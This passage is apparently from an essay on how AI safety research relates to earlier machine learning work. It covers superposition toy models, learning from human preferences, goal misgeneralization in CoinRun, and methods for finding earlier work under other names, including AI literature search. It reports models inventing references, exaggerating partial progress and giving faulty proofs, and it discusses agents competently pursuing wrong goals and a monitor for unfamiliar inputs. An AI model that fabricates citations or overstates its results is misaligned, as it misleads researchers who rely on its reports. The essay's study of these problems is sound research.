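The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Two equally important features in opposite directions add 2I to the second sum, while dropping one of them adds only I to the first, so the network does better by dropping one. With a ReLU, opposite directions cause no error when only one of the features is present, because the ReLU sets the unwanted negative output to zero.

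The best arrangement also changed abruptly as Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered. The network switched between dropping the second feature, having it share the dimension with the first, and giving it the whole dimension. The team called this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

They then tested whether a network could calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. The network had to find the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two neurons, one for positive numbers and one for negative, so 40 neurons should handle 20 features. With 100 features that were rare enough, every neuron helped calculate several of them, and the network still computed useful approximations.

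### What the safety motive contributed

Elhage and colleagues say that much of the interest in superposition came from safety. They wanted to list every feature in a network, because a full list could reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for, or help show that the network would never deliberately deceive people. If each neuron had one meaning, researchers could make this list by going through the neurons one at a time, but superposition makes that impossible.

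Research on disentanglement often assumed that a small number of important factors explain the data. That assumption is reasonable for controlling the lighting in a picture, but someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour can't ignore a feature because it is rare. The toy model experiments therefore treat rarity and importance as separate quantities and test what happens to features that matter little to the network's overall performance.

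But the safety motive doesn't fully explain the experiment. Olah, who suggested the toy model, had been trying to understand individual neurons for years, and neurons with several meanings were an obstacle to that work whether or not AI was dangerous. A curious researcher with no interest in safety could have run the same experiment. A complete list of features also wouldn't settle the safety question. A language model needs some representation of deception to understand a novel, so researchers would still have to show that the deception feature doesn't influence the model's own decisions.

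### How new were the toy models?

Casper argued that polysemanticity and superposition were less new than they seemed. By his account, Bengio and colleagues had described entanglement in 2012, and Arora and colleagues had applied "polysemous" and "superposition" to embeddings in 2016. In 2017, Olah and others wrote about neurons with several unrelated meanings, which they called "polysemantic" in 2020, when the standard word was still "entanglement". Casper thought Olah's group knew about the older research but had barely discussed it. He feared the new words would cut a generation of safety researchers off from useful methods.

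Casper had a similar complaint about the softmax linear unit, a 2022 design from Anthropic that makes neurons in a layer compete so that each is more likely to have a single meaning. Competition between neurons was an old way to reduce entanglement, and a well-known 2012 image network had already used a form of it. Casper said that the paper introducing the design engaged very little with such work.

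Elhage and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and included a discussion of disentanglement, compressed sensing and neuroscience that Casper acknowledged was much more thorough. They claimed only to know of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network. But their discussion of related work left out Arora and colleagues, whose 2,000 directions far outnumbered the few hundred dimensions of a typical word vector.

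The two experiments still support different conclusions. Sparse coding will return a large set of directions because researchers ask it to, and nobody can check those directions against a true list of word senses. In the toy model, researchers know the true features and can make superposition appear or disappear by changing how rare those features are. Arora and colleagues' central claim is that a word's vector combines its senses and that sparse coding can recover them, while the toy-model paper's central claim is about when and why a network stores extra features. By Patinkin's test these are different discoveries, and on Merton's scale the earlier one is an anticipation.

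Casper's complaint applies more strongly to the work that followed the toy model. Elhage and colleagues suggested finding the features of a trained network by treating it as a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem. Safety researchers later did this with sparse autoencoders, which proved less useful on practical tasks than many had hoped. This use of sparse coding was much closer to the 2016 method than the toy model had been. A reader of the 2016 paper could have tried it on a larger network's activations years earlier.

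### What researchers did with the toy models

The experiment was small enough for other groups to check easily. Before publication, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the results with their own code, working from a description in a draft. Redwood's team found that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, and found a type of solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. By asking other groups to check its work, the original team got the kind of independent confirmation that people credit to rediscovery.

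Later researchers have used the toy model for several purposes. Elhage and colleagues had found that as superposition formed, toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which calls the toy model "the standard theoretical model of superposition", tested whether superposition causes this vulnerability by varying how rare the features were in a model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. It found that in the toy model, superposition and vulnerability each affect the other.

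*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the model to test a method for splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts. Each part should correspond to one known feature, so researchers can check whether the method is right. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the theory by making all features equally important and working out when a network stores all of them and when it stores only some.

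The model also appears in general accounts of deep learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) teaches it as part of the theory of deep learning, but warns that the phase diagram is "a conceptual map" and not a theorem about every layer of every network. Elhage and colleagues had similar doubts. They expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

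### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The programmer normally writes a rule that calculates the reward. Writing this rule is easy for a video game with a score, but hard for a task such as cleaning a house, where a robot rewarded for removing dust might rip open the sofa to find more.

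Machine learning researchers had been training agents from human feedback for years before safety researchers took up the problem. In TAMER, a system from 2009, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict those signals. Other researchers had people compare two examples of behaviour, since people often find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to score each one. By 2017 there was enough of this work for Christian Wirth and colleagues to publish a survey.

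Paul Christiano and colleagues, some of whom worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the approach to deep neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the method as a loop with four stages:

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and the system saves short clips of its behaviour.
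2. A person looks at pairs of clips and says which is better, or that they are equally good.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of a clip a reward.
4. The agent practises getting a high reward from this model, and the loop starts again with its new behaviour.

The third stage uses a standard formula for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives two clips, then

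P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 3 and 2, for example, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will prefer the first clip. If the person chooses the second, training raises the second clip's total and lowers the first's.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their comparisons were "very similar" to those in earlier work by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Unlike Wilson's group, they didn't assume they could restart the agent from any situation. The two clips in a pair therefore usually began differently, which made them harder to compare, but the method worked even when the people comparing them knew nothing about the algorithm. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that the method could need human feedback on as little as 1 per cent of the agent's actions. To save people's time, the system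 trained several reward models and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most.

The 2017 paper is a clear case of "knew and cited". The survey likewise describes it as an extension of earlier methods to deep reinforcement learning. Earlier work had shown that an agent can learn from human comparisons, and the 2017 paper's main claim was that this could require little enough human feedback to be practical for training deep networks on complicated tasks.

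The safety motive did not clearly lead to a different kind of experiment. Safety researchers and people building ordinary robots both wanted to give their systems goals that nobody can write down. The motive may have had more influence on what researchers chose to improve, since a method for controlling very capable systems has to work on difficult tasks without constant supervision.

OpenAI and other companies later used the same basic loop to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. This made language models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text, but also much easier to sell. Whether it has reduced the risk of catastrophe depends on how much it sped up the development of more powerful systems, and people in the safety community disagree about that.

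### Goal misgeneralization

A network can do well in training for the wrong reasons. An image classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning. They use a related term, underspecification, when the training data and tests can't distinguish between several possible rules. Two classifiers might both score 95 per cent on a test set, although one relies on the animal and the other on the grass.

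Safety researchers had a related worry that a capable agent might learn a goal that matched the intended one during training but led to very different behaviour later. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment that illustrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere after training, the agents often ran straight past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. When the coin's position varied in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it less often.

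An expert on shortcut learning would recognise this result. Going to the end of the level was a shortcut, and the training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. The new part was measuring the agent's skill separately from its goal. Falling into pits would have shown a lack of skill, but the agent played well while pursuing something that earned no reward. This distinction matters little for a classifier, which either gives the right label or doesn't, but it matters a great deal for an agent, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

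By Patinkin's test, the two groups' central messages overlap but aren't the same. Both groups say that success in training doesn't reveal which rule a network has learned, and the safety researchers add that an agent's abilities can carry over to a new situation when its goal doesn't. This reframing was useful because it suggested something new to measure. But the experiment doesn't prove that the agent has a goal in any rich sense. A network that had only learned to keep moving right would behave much the same, and researchers would need to look inside it to tell the difference.

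### Did translation into machine learning terms do harm?

Safety researchers often tried to describe their ideas in terms that machine learning researchers would accept. Richard Ngo argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that this was mostly a mistake. An "ontology" here is the set of basic concepts a community uses to describe its subject, and "alignment" is the problem of making an AI system do what people intend.

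Ngo's main evidence is that safety concepts turned out to describe language models better. In older reinforcement learning, people were supposed to give an agent its goal through a reward, so even the idea of telling an AI what to do in plain English didn't fit. Neither did situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation. Both ideas are now common in machine learning, though Ngo thinks researchers added them without working out how they fit with the field's other ideas.

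Ngo also thinks that translation confused the safety community, and he gives goal misgeneralization as an example. "Misgeneralize" implies that there is one correct way to generalize from the training data, but Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that "correct" isn't well defined. In CoinRun, for example, "get the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training levels equally well. Machine learning researchers already call this underspecification, which would have expressed Ngo's point better than the new term. The confusion may therefore have come more from a poor choice of words than from translation itself.

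Ngo allows for some exceptions. He thinks that putting "out-of-context reasoning" into machine learning terms may have helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments. He also thinks machine learning researchers are good at making safety researchers more precise and better informed about earlier work. He applies his criticism to his own side too, arguing that newer safety terms such as "scheming" are now too vague for clear thinking. He would rather let new concepts develop longer before exposing them to researchers who think in different terms.

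Some readers gave evidence for his view. One recalled that OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalization, which studies whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, was meant to present alignment as a problem that machine learning researchers could work on. That reader thought the attempt had failed and that its failure was somewhat predictable.

Others objected to Ngo's alternative. He had praised people outside the main safety organisations who describe language models in terms of personas, the characters a model can take on. One commenter called this work "unfalsifiable just so stories" and thought that ordinary safety research at AI companies did more good. Another replied that the persona work had probably helped guide Evans's experiments. A third said that recent work at Anthropic was meant to make the idea clear to sceptics and test where it fails. A commenter who works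 on scheming thought it unrealistic to delay experiments until everyone agreed on a scientific account of honesty.

Ngo's examples show that some safety concepts were valuable, but he doesn't count the ones that produced nothing useful. The toy models are also evidence against his general advice. Elhage and colleagues expressed a safety problem as a small network with a standard loss, related it to compressed sensing, and gave other researchers something they could test the same week. Translating safety ideas into machine learning terms seems to have helped more when it produced an experiment than when it only produced a more acceptable name.

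One of Casper's critics had defended reframing by arguing that a new description can reveal consequences that were hard to see in the old one. That argument would hold even if the two communities weren't separate. The usual example is classical mechanics. Predicting the swing of a pendulum with Newton's laws requires calculating the force in the rod at every moment. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's later version describes the pendulum by a single angle and its energy, so that force doesn't need to be calculated. Both versions make the same predictions, but physicists relied heavily on Lagrange's approach when they developed quantum theory.

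The change from "entanglement" to "superposition" may have helped in a similar way. "Entanglement" suggests a mess to clear up, while "superposition" suggests that the network benefits from packing features together, which naturally raises the question of when it does. Still, Lagrange knew Newton's work thoroughly, and readers can more easily judge whether a reframing reveals anything new when its author says what it reframes.

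### Would machine learning have got there anyway?

If mainstream researchers would soon have run the same experiments, the safety motive made less difference. Gavin Leech, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, addressed part of this question by estimating how much ordinary academic research contributes to safety. His figures describe the field around 2019. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and calculated the share of their work that was relevant as

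(C × k × L) + (S × L)

C is the share of research aimed at making AI more capable, and k is the part of that research that also helps make present systems safe. S is the share aimed directly at making present systems safe. L is the part of all this safety work that would also help with far more advanced systems.

If, for illustration, C is 90 per cent, k and S are each 5 per cent, and L is 10 per cent, the relevant share is 0.95 per cent, or about 855 of 90,000 researchers. Leech assumed that their work is 80 per cent less useful than research aimed at advanced AI, which would make them equivalent to about 171 safety researchers. He counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them full-time. He concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the safety community's.

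The answer depends heavily on the discount applied to research by people who don't have catastrophic risk in mind. One reader suggested that such research might be only 10 per cent less useful, or as much as 98 per cent less. The 855 academics in the illustration above would then be equivalent to between 17 and 770 safety researchers.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, thought Leech's discount was too small. He guessed that the safety community did about 70 per cent of the work by value, because the central problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. He pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, including TAMER, but had named two from the safety community in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he knew about. He later judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument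 is sound".

Other replies suggested that the answer depends on the problem. A commenter who was deploying AI systems in hospitals said that companies had strong commercial reasons to make their systems reliable, so reliability work would happen anyway. They also thought that over 90 per cent of research on explaining AI systems revealed little about how they work inside, and that Olah's Circuits research was the only real exception. This was one person's impression and leaves out much of the work by NLP researchers, but it fits the idea that safety motives mattered most where nobody expected to make money. Another reader thought that general progress in a field helps with nearby problems at first, but less and less as the field branches out.

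Leech's estimate measures how relevant academic research is, not whether academics would have made a particular discovery, so we have to look at individual cases. Machine learning researchers would almost certainly have extended preference learning to deep networks anyway, since the method already existed and companies needed it. Ben Garfinkel, whom Leech cited in the discussion, made the general point that nobody can sell a house-cleaning robot until someone has found a way to give it the right goals. Safety researchers may have made the extension to deep networks happen a few years earlier.

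The CoinRun result would probably have appeared before long too. OpenAI had created the game to study how agents cope with unfamiliar levels, and someone only had to move the coin. But researchers who measured only the score might have recorded the result as another failure to generalize.

The toy models are the least certain case. Most of what the experiment needed was available by 2016, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no similar demonstration in the six years that followed. Because they also overlooked the closest predecessor, this is only weak evidence that none existed. Even so, the delay suggests that few people were looking for an explanation of when networks store rare features. The safety motive seems to have changed this experiment more than the others, though preference learning had by far the largest practical effect.

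| Case | What earlier researchers had shown | What the safety-motivated work did differently | What came of it | Same central message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | A word's vector combines its senses, and sparse coding can recover them | Used known features to test when and why a network stores more of them than it has dimensions | A standard model for theory and for testing new methods | No, but the earlier work anticipated it |
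| Learning from human preferences | Agents can learn from people's approval or comparisons | Made the method cheap enough for deep networks and complicated tasks | Companies used it to train chatbots | No, an acknowledged extension |
| Goal misgeneralization | Networks learn shortcuts, and training may not settle which rule they learn | Measured an agent's skill separately from its goal | A simple demonstration of a worry that had been mostly theoretical | Partly |

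## How should researchers search for earlier work under other names?

Elhage and colleagues discussed plenty of earlier research on superposition but missed the 2016 paper closest to theirs, even though it also used that word. Most searches are harder because the earlier authors called the idea something else.

*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, two people favoured the same term less than 20 per cent of the time. A person who searches only for their own first choice of word will therefore usually miss what someone else has filed under theirs.

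Searching with more terms improves the chance of finding earlier work. If each term had a 20 per cent chance of matching, independently of the others, five terms would all fail 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵) and ten would all fail 11 per cent. Real synonyms aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller. Searching the full text also helps, because a paper contains thousands of words besides its author's favourite term. A name that a team has just coined is the worst search term, because no earlier author could have used it.

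Furnas and colleagues proposed storing many names for each thing. Durusau, who blogs about indexing, quotes their finding that these aliases can raise success rates three- to fivefold.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Two groups can also publish findings that complement each other without either knowing the other exists. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that he looked for pairs of complementary research literatures that had no articles in common.

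His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a search tool based on his ideas, describes the steps:

1. Swanson searched for articles about Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. He turned to the research on those properties of blood and looked for articles whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's.
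3. Some of these articles reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. He put the two findings together and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Swanson published the medical argument in 1986. In a 1989 journal letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, he reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had since tested fish oil on 32 patients. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group after six weeks. Only patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease benefited. In five of the 11 such patients who took fish oil, the test could no longer bring on an attack, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. The trial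 was small, but its results fit Swanson's prediction.

The method was harder than it looks in hindsight. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked topics possibly connected to Raynaud's by how many intermediate topics they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. The same paper points out that Swanson didn't start with only Raynaud's and an open question, contrary to the usual account. It is much easier to check the steps between two given subjects than to pick the second subject from a thousand candidates.

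Swanson was joining two halves of an argument, whereas a researcher worried about rediscovery wants to know whether somebody already has the whole idea. Both have the same problem, because following references won't lead from one literature to another if neither cites the other. Swanson found the connection by searching for a property that both literatures discussed, and this also works for a method with two names.

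### A search procedure

The following procedure can take anything from an afternoon to a week:

1. State the idea without its name. Write down what goes into the method, what it does and what comes out, in words that an outsider would understand.
2. List other fields that face the same problem. Ask who else would want this outcome, including people with no interest in AI, and find out what they call it.
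3. Search by function and by formula. Try several short descriptions of what the method achieves, then look for its main equation. Fields that use different words often use the same mathematics.
4. Follow citations from one good match. Its references lead back to the origin of the idea, and later papers that cite it often contain criticisms and better versions.
5. Check surveys and textbooks. A survey lists the names a field uses, and a method in a textbook is certainly not new.
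6. Ask a specialist. Send the description from step 1 to someone in the likeliest field, and ask what they would call it.
7. Record the search. Note the databases, terms and dates, the closest matches, and why each one is or isn't the same idea.

The fourth step matters most when the vocabulary differs. To build lists of relevant papers for a test of search tools, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarQuest*, followed references and later citations from their best matches, because a direct search can miss papers that use other terms.

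Comparing two separate searches gives a rough idea of when to stop. Suppose one search finds ten relevant papers, another finds eight, and four appear in both. The second search found four of the first one's ten, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all relevant papers, there are about 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The two searches found 14 different papers, so about six are still missing. This estimate is usually too low because two searches by the same person tend to miss the same papers, so it is better to have someone from another field do the second search.

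### An example: detecting unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a safety team wants an alarm that goes off when a language model meets an input unlike those it is used to. The team runs many ordinary texts through the model and records the average μᵢ and the typical spread σᵢ of each activation. For a new text with activations x₁ to xₙ, it calculates

D² = ((x₁ − μ₁) / σ₁)² + … + ((xₙ − μₙ) / σₙ)²

and raises the alarm if D² is above some threshold. For example, suppose there are two activations, with averages of 2 and 10 and spreads of 1 and 5. A text that produces activations of 5 and 15 has a D² of 3² + 1², or 10. The second activation moved further from its average, but the first contributes more because it normally varies so little.

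The team calls this a "familiarity monitor", searches for that phrase, and finds only psychology papers about human memory. If it stopped there, it would conclude that the method was new.

The team instead follows the procedure and writes: "We have a trained model, a set of ordinary inputs and one new input. We measure how far the new input's activations are from those of the ordinary inputs. We get a warning that the model's answer may be unreliable." The team then asks who else needs such a warning.

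| Who has a similar problem | What they want to know | Terms to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | Does this input differ from the training data? | Out-of-distribution detection, novelty detection |
| Computer vision researchers | Does this picture show a kind of object that was absent from training? | Open-set recognition |
| Banks and network security staff | Is this payment or login unusual? | Anomaly detection, outlier detection |
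| Factory engineers | Has the machinery drifted from its normal state? | Process monitoring, fault detection |
| Chemists | Is this molecule similar enough to the known ones for a model's prediction to be reliable? | Applicability domain |

Researchers can also find the same work by searching for the formula. A search for a squared distance from the average, scaled by the spread, soon turns up the Mahalanobis distance, which statisticians have used since the 1930s. It generalizes the team's formula to account for activations that rise and fall together. Searching for "Mahalanobis distance" and "out-of-distribution detection" then brings up machine learning papers that apply it to a network's activations.

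The team can work forward from one of those papers to later ones about where the method struggles, such as on inputs that differ only slightly from familiar ones. A specialist would probably also advise comparing the team's monitor with a standard baseline, the network's own confidence in its answer.

Some results will use the same words for a different problem. A search for "novelty detection" might bring up work on whether a patent application is original. The description from step 1 helps rule these out, because a real predecessor should have much the same inputs and outcome.

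### What AI search adds

Language models can do much of this work, and researchers can give them the name-free description directly. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy. He and his co-authors had proved a theorem about what they called a "ratio cover", a small set of points that can stand in for a much larger set. With a ratio of 2, the point (6, 4) can stand in for (10, 8), because doubling it gives (12, 8), which is at least as large in each coordinate.

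They gave GPT-5 the theorem and asked for similar results in other areas. It replied that a ratio cover was essentially an "approximate Pareto set", a term from research on decisions that trade one benefit against another. GPT-5 also pointed to a paper from 2000 that looked irrelevant until they worked through its proof. The connection led them to extend their own theorem.

In systematic tests, AI search tools found far more relevant papers than an ordinary search engine, but they still missed many. On 1,111 computer science questions, Pan and colleagues found that the best AI search system returned 31 per cent of the relevant papers in its first 100 results, compared with 8 per cent for Google Scholar. On 100 questions that researchers had checked more carefully, two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 65 per cent and 42 per cent of the relevant papers. GPT-5.6-Sol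 tried many different wordings, and its searches averaged only three words. Pan and colleagues think this may partly explain its lead, and researchers can easily do the same.

The systems often failed on questions that excluded a topic. One question was about copying data to remote sites but not copying it locally. All three systems treated local copying as another search term and found none of the eight correct papers. Someone searching for "detection of unfamiliar inputs, but not in images" might have the same problem.

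In *Inspire*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to finding a predecessor under another name. They described the problem that each of 476 recent computer science papers addressed, leaving out the solution, and had AI models look for earlier work that the paper had built on. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found at least one such work for 72 per cent of the papers, and at least three for 32 per cent of the papers that had at least three to find. On average it found only 21.5 per cent of the earlier works.

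Most of the works the models missed never appeared in their search results, so more varied searches might help more than reading the same results more carefully. But extra searching isn't enough by itself, since Gemini 3.5 Flash made many more calls to the search tools than Claude Opus 5 and found less.

Finding baselines is also difficult. *LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the text of AI papers to identify which earlier methods each paper used as comparisons, then tested 19 search systems on chains of these comparisons. The best AI agent returned 32 per cent of the right papers in its first 20 results. The average across systems was 28 per cent for papers one comparison away and 7 per cent for those three away. A team that finds only the latest version of a method can therefore easily miss its predecessors, and should follow the references back by hand.

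In the last two tests, the correct answers are works that the authors already cited or compared their own work with. A system that found a predecessor they had overlooked would get no credit, which is a serious limitation when the goal is to detect rediscovery. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, says it is unclear whether AI agents can find earlier work when its wording doesn't make its relevance explicit. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best tools can do now.

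### "Open" problems that someone had already solved

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the more than a thousand problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left scattered across his papers. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. The site is therefore useful for testing how well a search finds forgotten work, because nobody has supplied the answers in advance.

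In 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked GPT-5 to look for solutions to every open problem on the site. They report in Bubeck and colleagues' collection that it found published solutions to ten and notable partial progress on ten more. A keyword search would have had little chance of finding two of these solutions. One was in a paper that covered a more general class of functions and mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem. The other was in a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

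In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, try to solve 700 of Erdős's open problems. Aletheia's checker passed 212 answers. Experts could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and judged 137 to be wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. The remaining 13 correctly answered the question he intended.

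Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions. In five cases Aletheia had found the published solution itself. In the other four it worked out an answer, and people later discovered that someone had got there first:

- One problem was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.
- A 2014 blog post contained most of the argument for another.
- An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered a third, apparently without its authors realising it.
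- Less than two weeks before Aletheia's run, someone had posted the same construction in a comment about a different Erdős problem.

Feng and colleagues found that checking the literature took longer than any other step. At one point they had counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts kept searching. They doubt that even the remaining four are all new.

Problems that were both listed as open and easy enough for Aletheia were especially likely to have a forgotten solution, so these results don't mean that most new-looking mathematics is old. Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians rarely duplicate published results like this. AI has also solved much harder problems since then. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls the early Erdős solutions low-hanging fruit and lists many later advances, including an OpenAI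 model's May 2026 disproof of a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points.

More worryingly, a model might reproduce a proof from its training data without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They checked Aletheia's records to make sure it hadn't looked up the four solutions it rediscovered, but they couldn't rule out that it had learned some of them in training.

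Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan ran into this problem with a question about error-correcting codes, in what Bubeck and colleagues call "a cautionary tale". GPT-5 first gave them several faulty arguments and cited a nonexistent answer on a question-and-answer site. It then produced an elegant, correct proof of half the result, and they found the other half themselves. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result online almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session what was known about the question, it named Alon's paper.

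Researchers who get an idea or a proof from a model should ask about earlier work separately, in a new session. This search can't find unpublished sources, however. Liu reports that when OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, researchers in the field suggested that some key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

Failed searches are worth sharing too. Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting notes on the Erdős site when a model had looked for a solution and found nothing. The better the search, the more reassuring such a note should be. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a predecessor exists. If the search would find an existing predecessor 70 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 11 per cent. If it would find one only 20 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 26 per cent.

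### Invented references

Language models sometimes make up papers, and reviewers often fail to notice. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, about 1 per cent of those accepted. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference from three NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

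Invented references are still uncommon, but they are increasing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases at a leading conference on computing education rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One invented reference listed four well-known researchers in the field who had not written a paper together that year, so recognising the names does not show that a reference is real.

These counts include references that people added while writing, so they don't show how often a careful search goes wrong. Sawhney and Sellke found no invented references in their Erdős searches with GPT-5, though the model sometimes exaggerated partial progress. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, writing in the same collection, found that invented references were rare and that some of them pointed him towards real papers. In any case, someone should open every paper, confirm that it exists, and read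 the passage that is supposed to contain the idea. This also catches the more common mistake of citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't contain.

### Read first or think first?

Safety researchers have often told newcomers to read little and start working. This advice has some merit. A person who reads the standard approach first may find it hard to imagine another, and early criticism can put people off an idea that deserves a fair test. Working on a problem also makes the literature easier to understand, because the reader knows which steps are hard.

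Gowers similarly compares asking AI for help to using a calculator, which people do better if they could do the sums themselves. He is most comfortable asking a model about something he could almost certainly work out, given time. GPT-5 once proved a step for him in 22 seconds, using a lemma he hadn't heard of, and he estimated that this saved him one to three hours.

But Zhivotovskiy's experience also shows the risk of searching late. He and his co-authors had already proved their theorem when they asked GPT-5 about it. The paper from 2000 complemented their result, but if it had contained the whole theorem, their proof would have been redundant.

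When to search depends mainly on how much time and money the next step will take. Thinking before searching suits open problems, where a fresh approach is valuable and little is lost by spending a few days on it. It also suits students, who can try to work out a known method before comparing their version with the published one. They should write down their ideas, with dates, before they read anything. The notes will show which ideas were their own and provide useful evidence if anyone later questions their independence.

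Reading first makes more sense when the team plans to use a standard tool, such as a probe, whose weaknesses others have already documented, or when a mistake could affect a decision about whether an AI system is safe to release. A project that will take months or require an expensive training run always warrants at least a short search before it starts.

A short search can save time overall even if it misses most earlier work. Suppose, as before, that one project in fifty has a predecessor that would save a team 26 weeks. Searching for half a day before each of the fifty projects takes five working weeks in all, so it saves time on average if it has more than a 19 per cent chance (5/26) of finding that predecessor. A full week of searching is best kept for projects where the first search turns up signs of earlier work or a lot of money is at stake.

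### After finding a predecessor

Researchers should first cite the earlier work where their paper introduces the idea, and say how much of the idea that work already contained. If they only include it in a long list of loosely related papers at the end, readers won't know that it contains the method.

The next step is to explain which terms correspond. In the example, the "familiarity monitor" is a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and "unfamiliar" means roughly what machine learning researchers call "out-of-distribution". Readers can then find the older work and apply its warnings. Saphra and Wiegreffe, for instance, treat sparse autoencoders as a kind of probe that needs no labels. If that description is right, an old objection to probes also applies to sparse autoencoders, namely that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

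The team should then run the earlier method as a baseline on the same data, since comparing the new method with a weak alternative can make an old idea look like an advance. If the two methods differ only in name, they will give the same results. If the new one does better, the team should find out which change caused the improvement.

Finally, the paper should state exactly what is new. The familiarity monitor's formula is old, but the team may have a new use for it. For example, the team could test whether the monitor's alarm goes off in the altered CoinRun levels, where agents play well but run past the coin. The paper's claim would then be about detecting a wrong goal behind competent behaviour, and readers could judge that claim without first working out that the formula is old.

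If the earlier work leaves nothing new to report, the team can still publish its work as a replication if it used a different model or dataset, or it can stop and use the time for something else. If the earlier work is found after publication, the team should correct the record, as Feng and colleagues did. When a reader pointed out the forum comment that had anticipated one of Aletheia's solutions, they added a dated note and reclassified the solution as a rediscovery.

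### Searching and citing forum posts

Academics who work on a topic that safety researchers care about should also search the Alignment Forum and LessWrong directly, because academic databases often leave them out. A doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam wrote in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* that academics mostly read work that is available at least as a preprint. They may therefore not know about ideas that appear only on those two sites.

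Researchers can cite an unreviewed post as the place where an idea appeared without claiming that the idea is correct, though some academics hesitate to do so. Feng and colleagues credited a blog post and a website comment in this way, and mathematicians could easily judge what each contained. A good citation gives the author, title and date, with a link to an archived copy in case the post changes. The same standard of resemblance should apply in both directions, so a vague remark in a forum thread doesn't deserve credit for a method that someone else worked out and tested.

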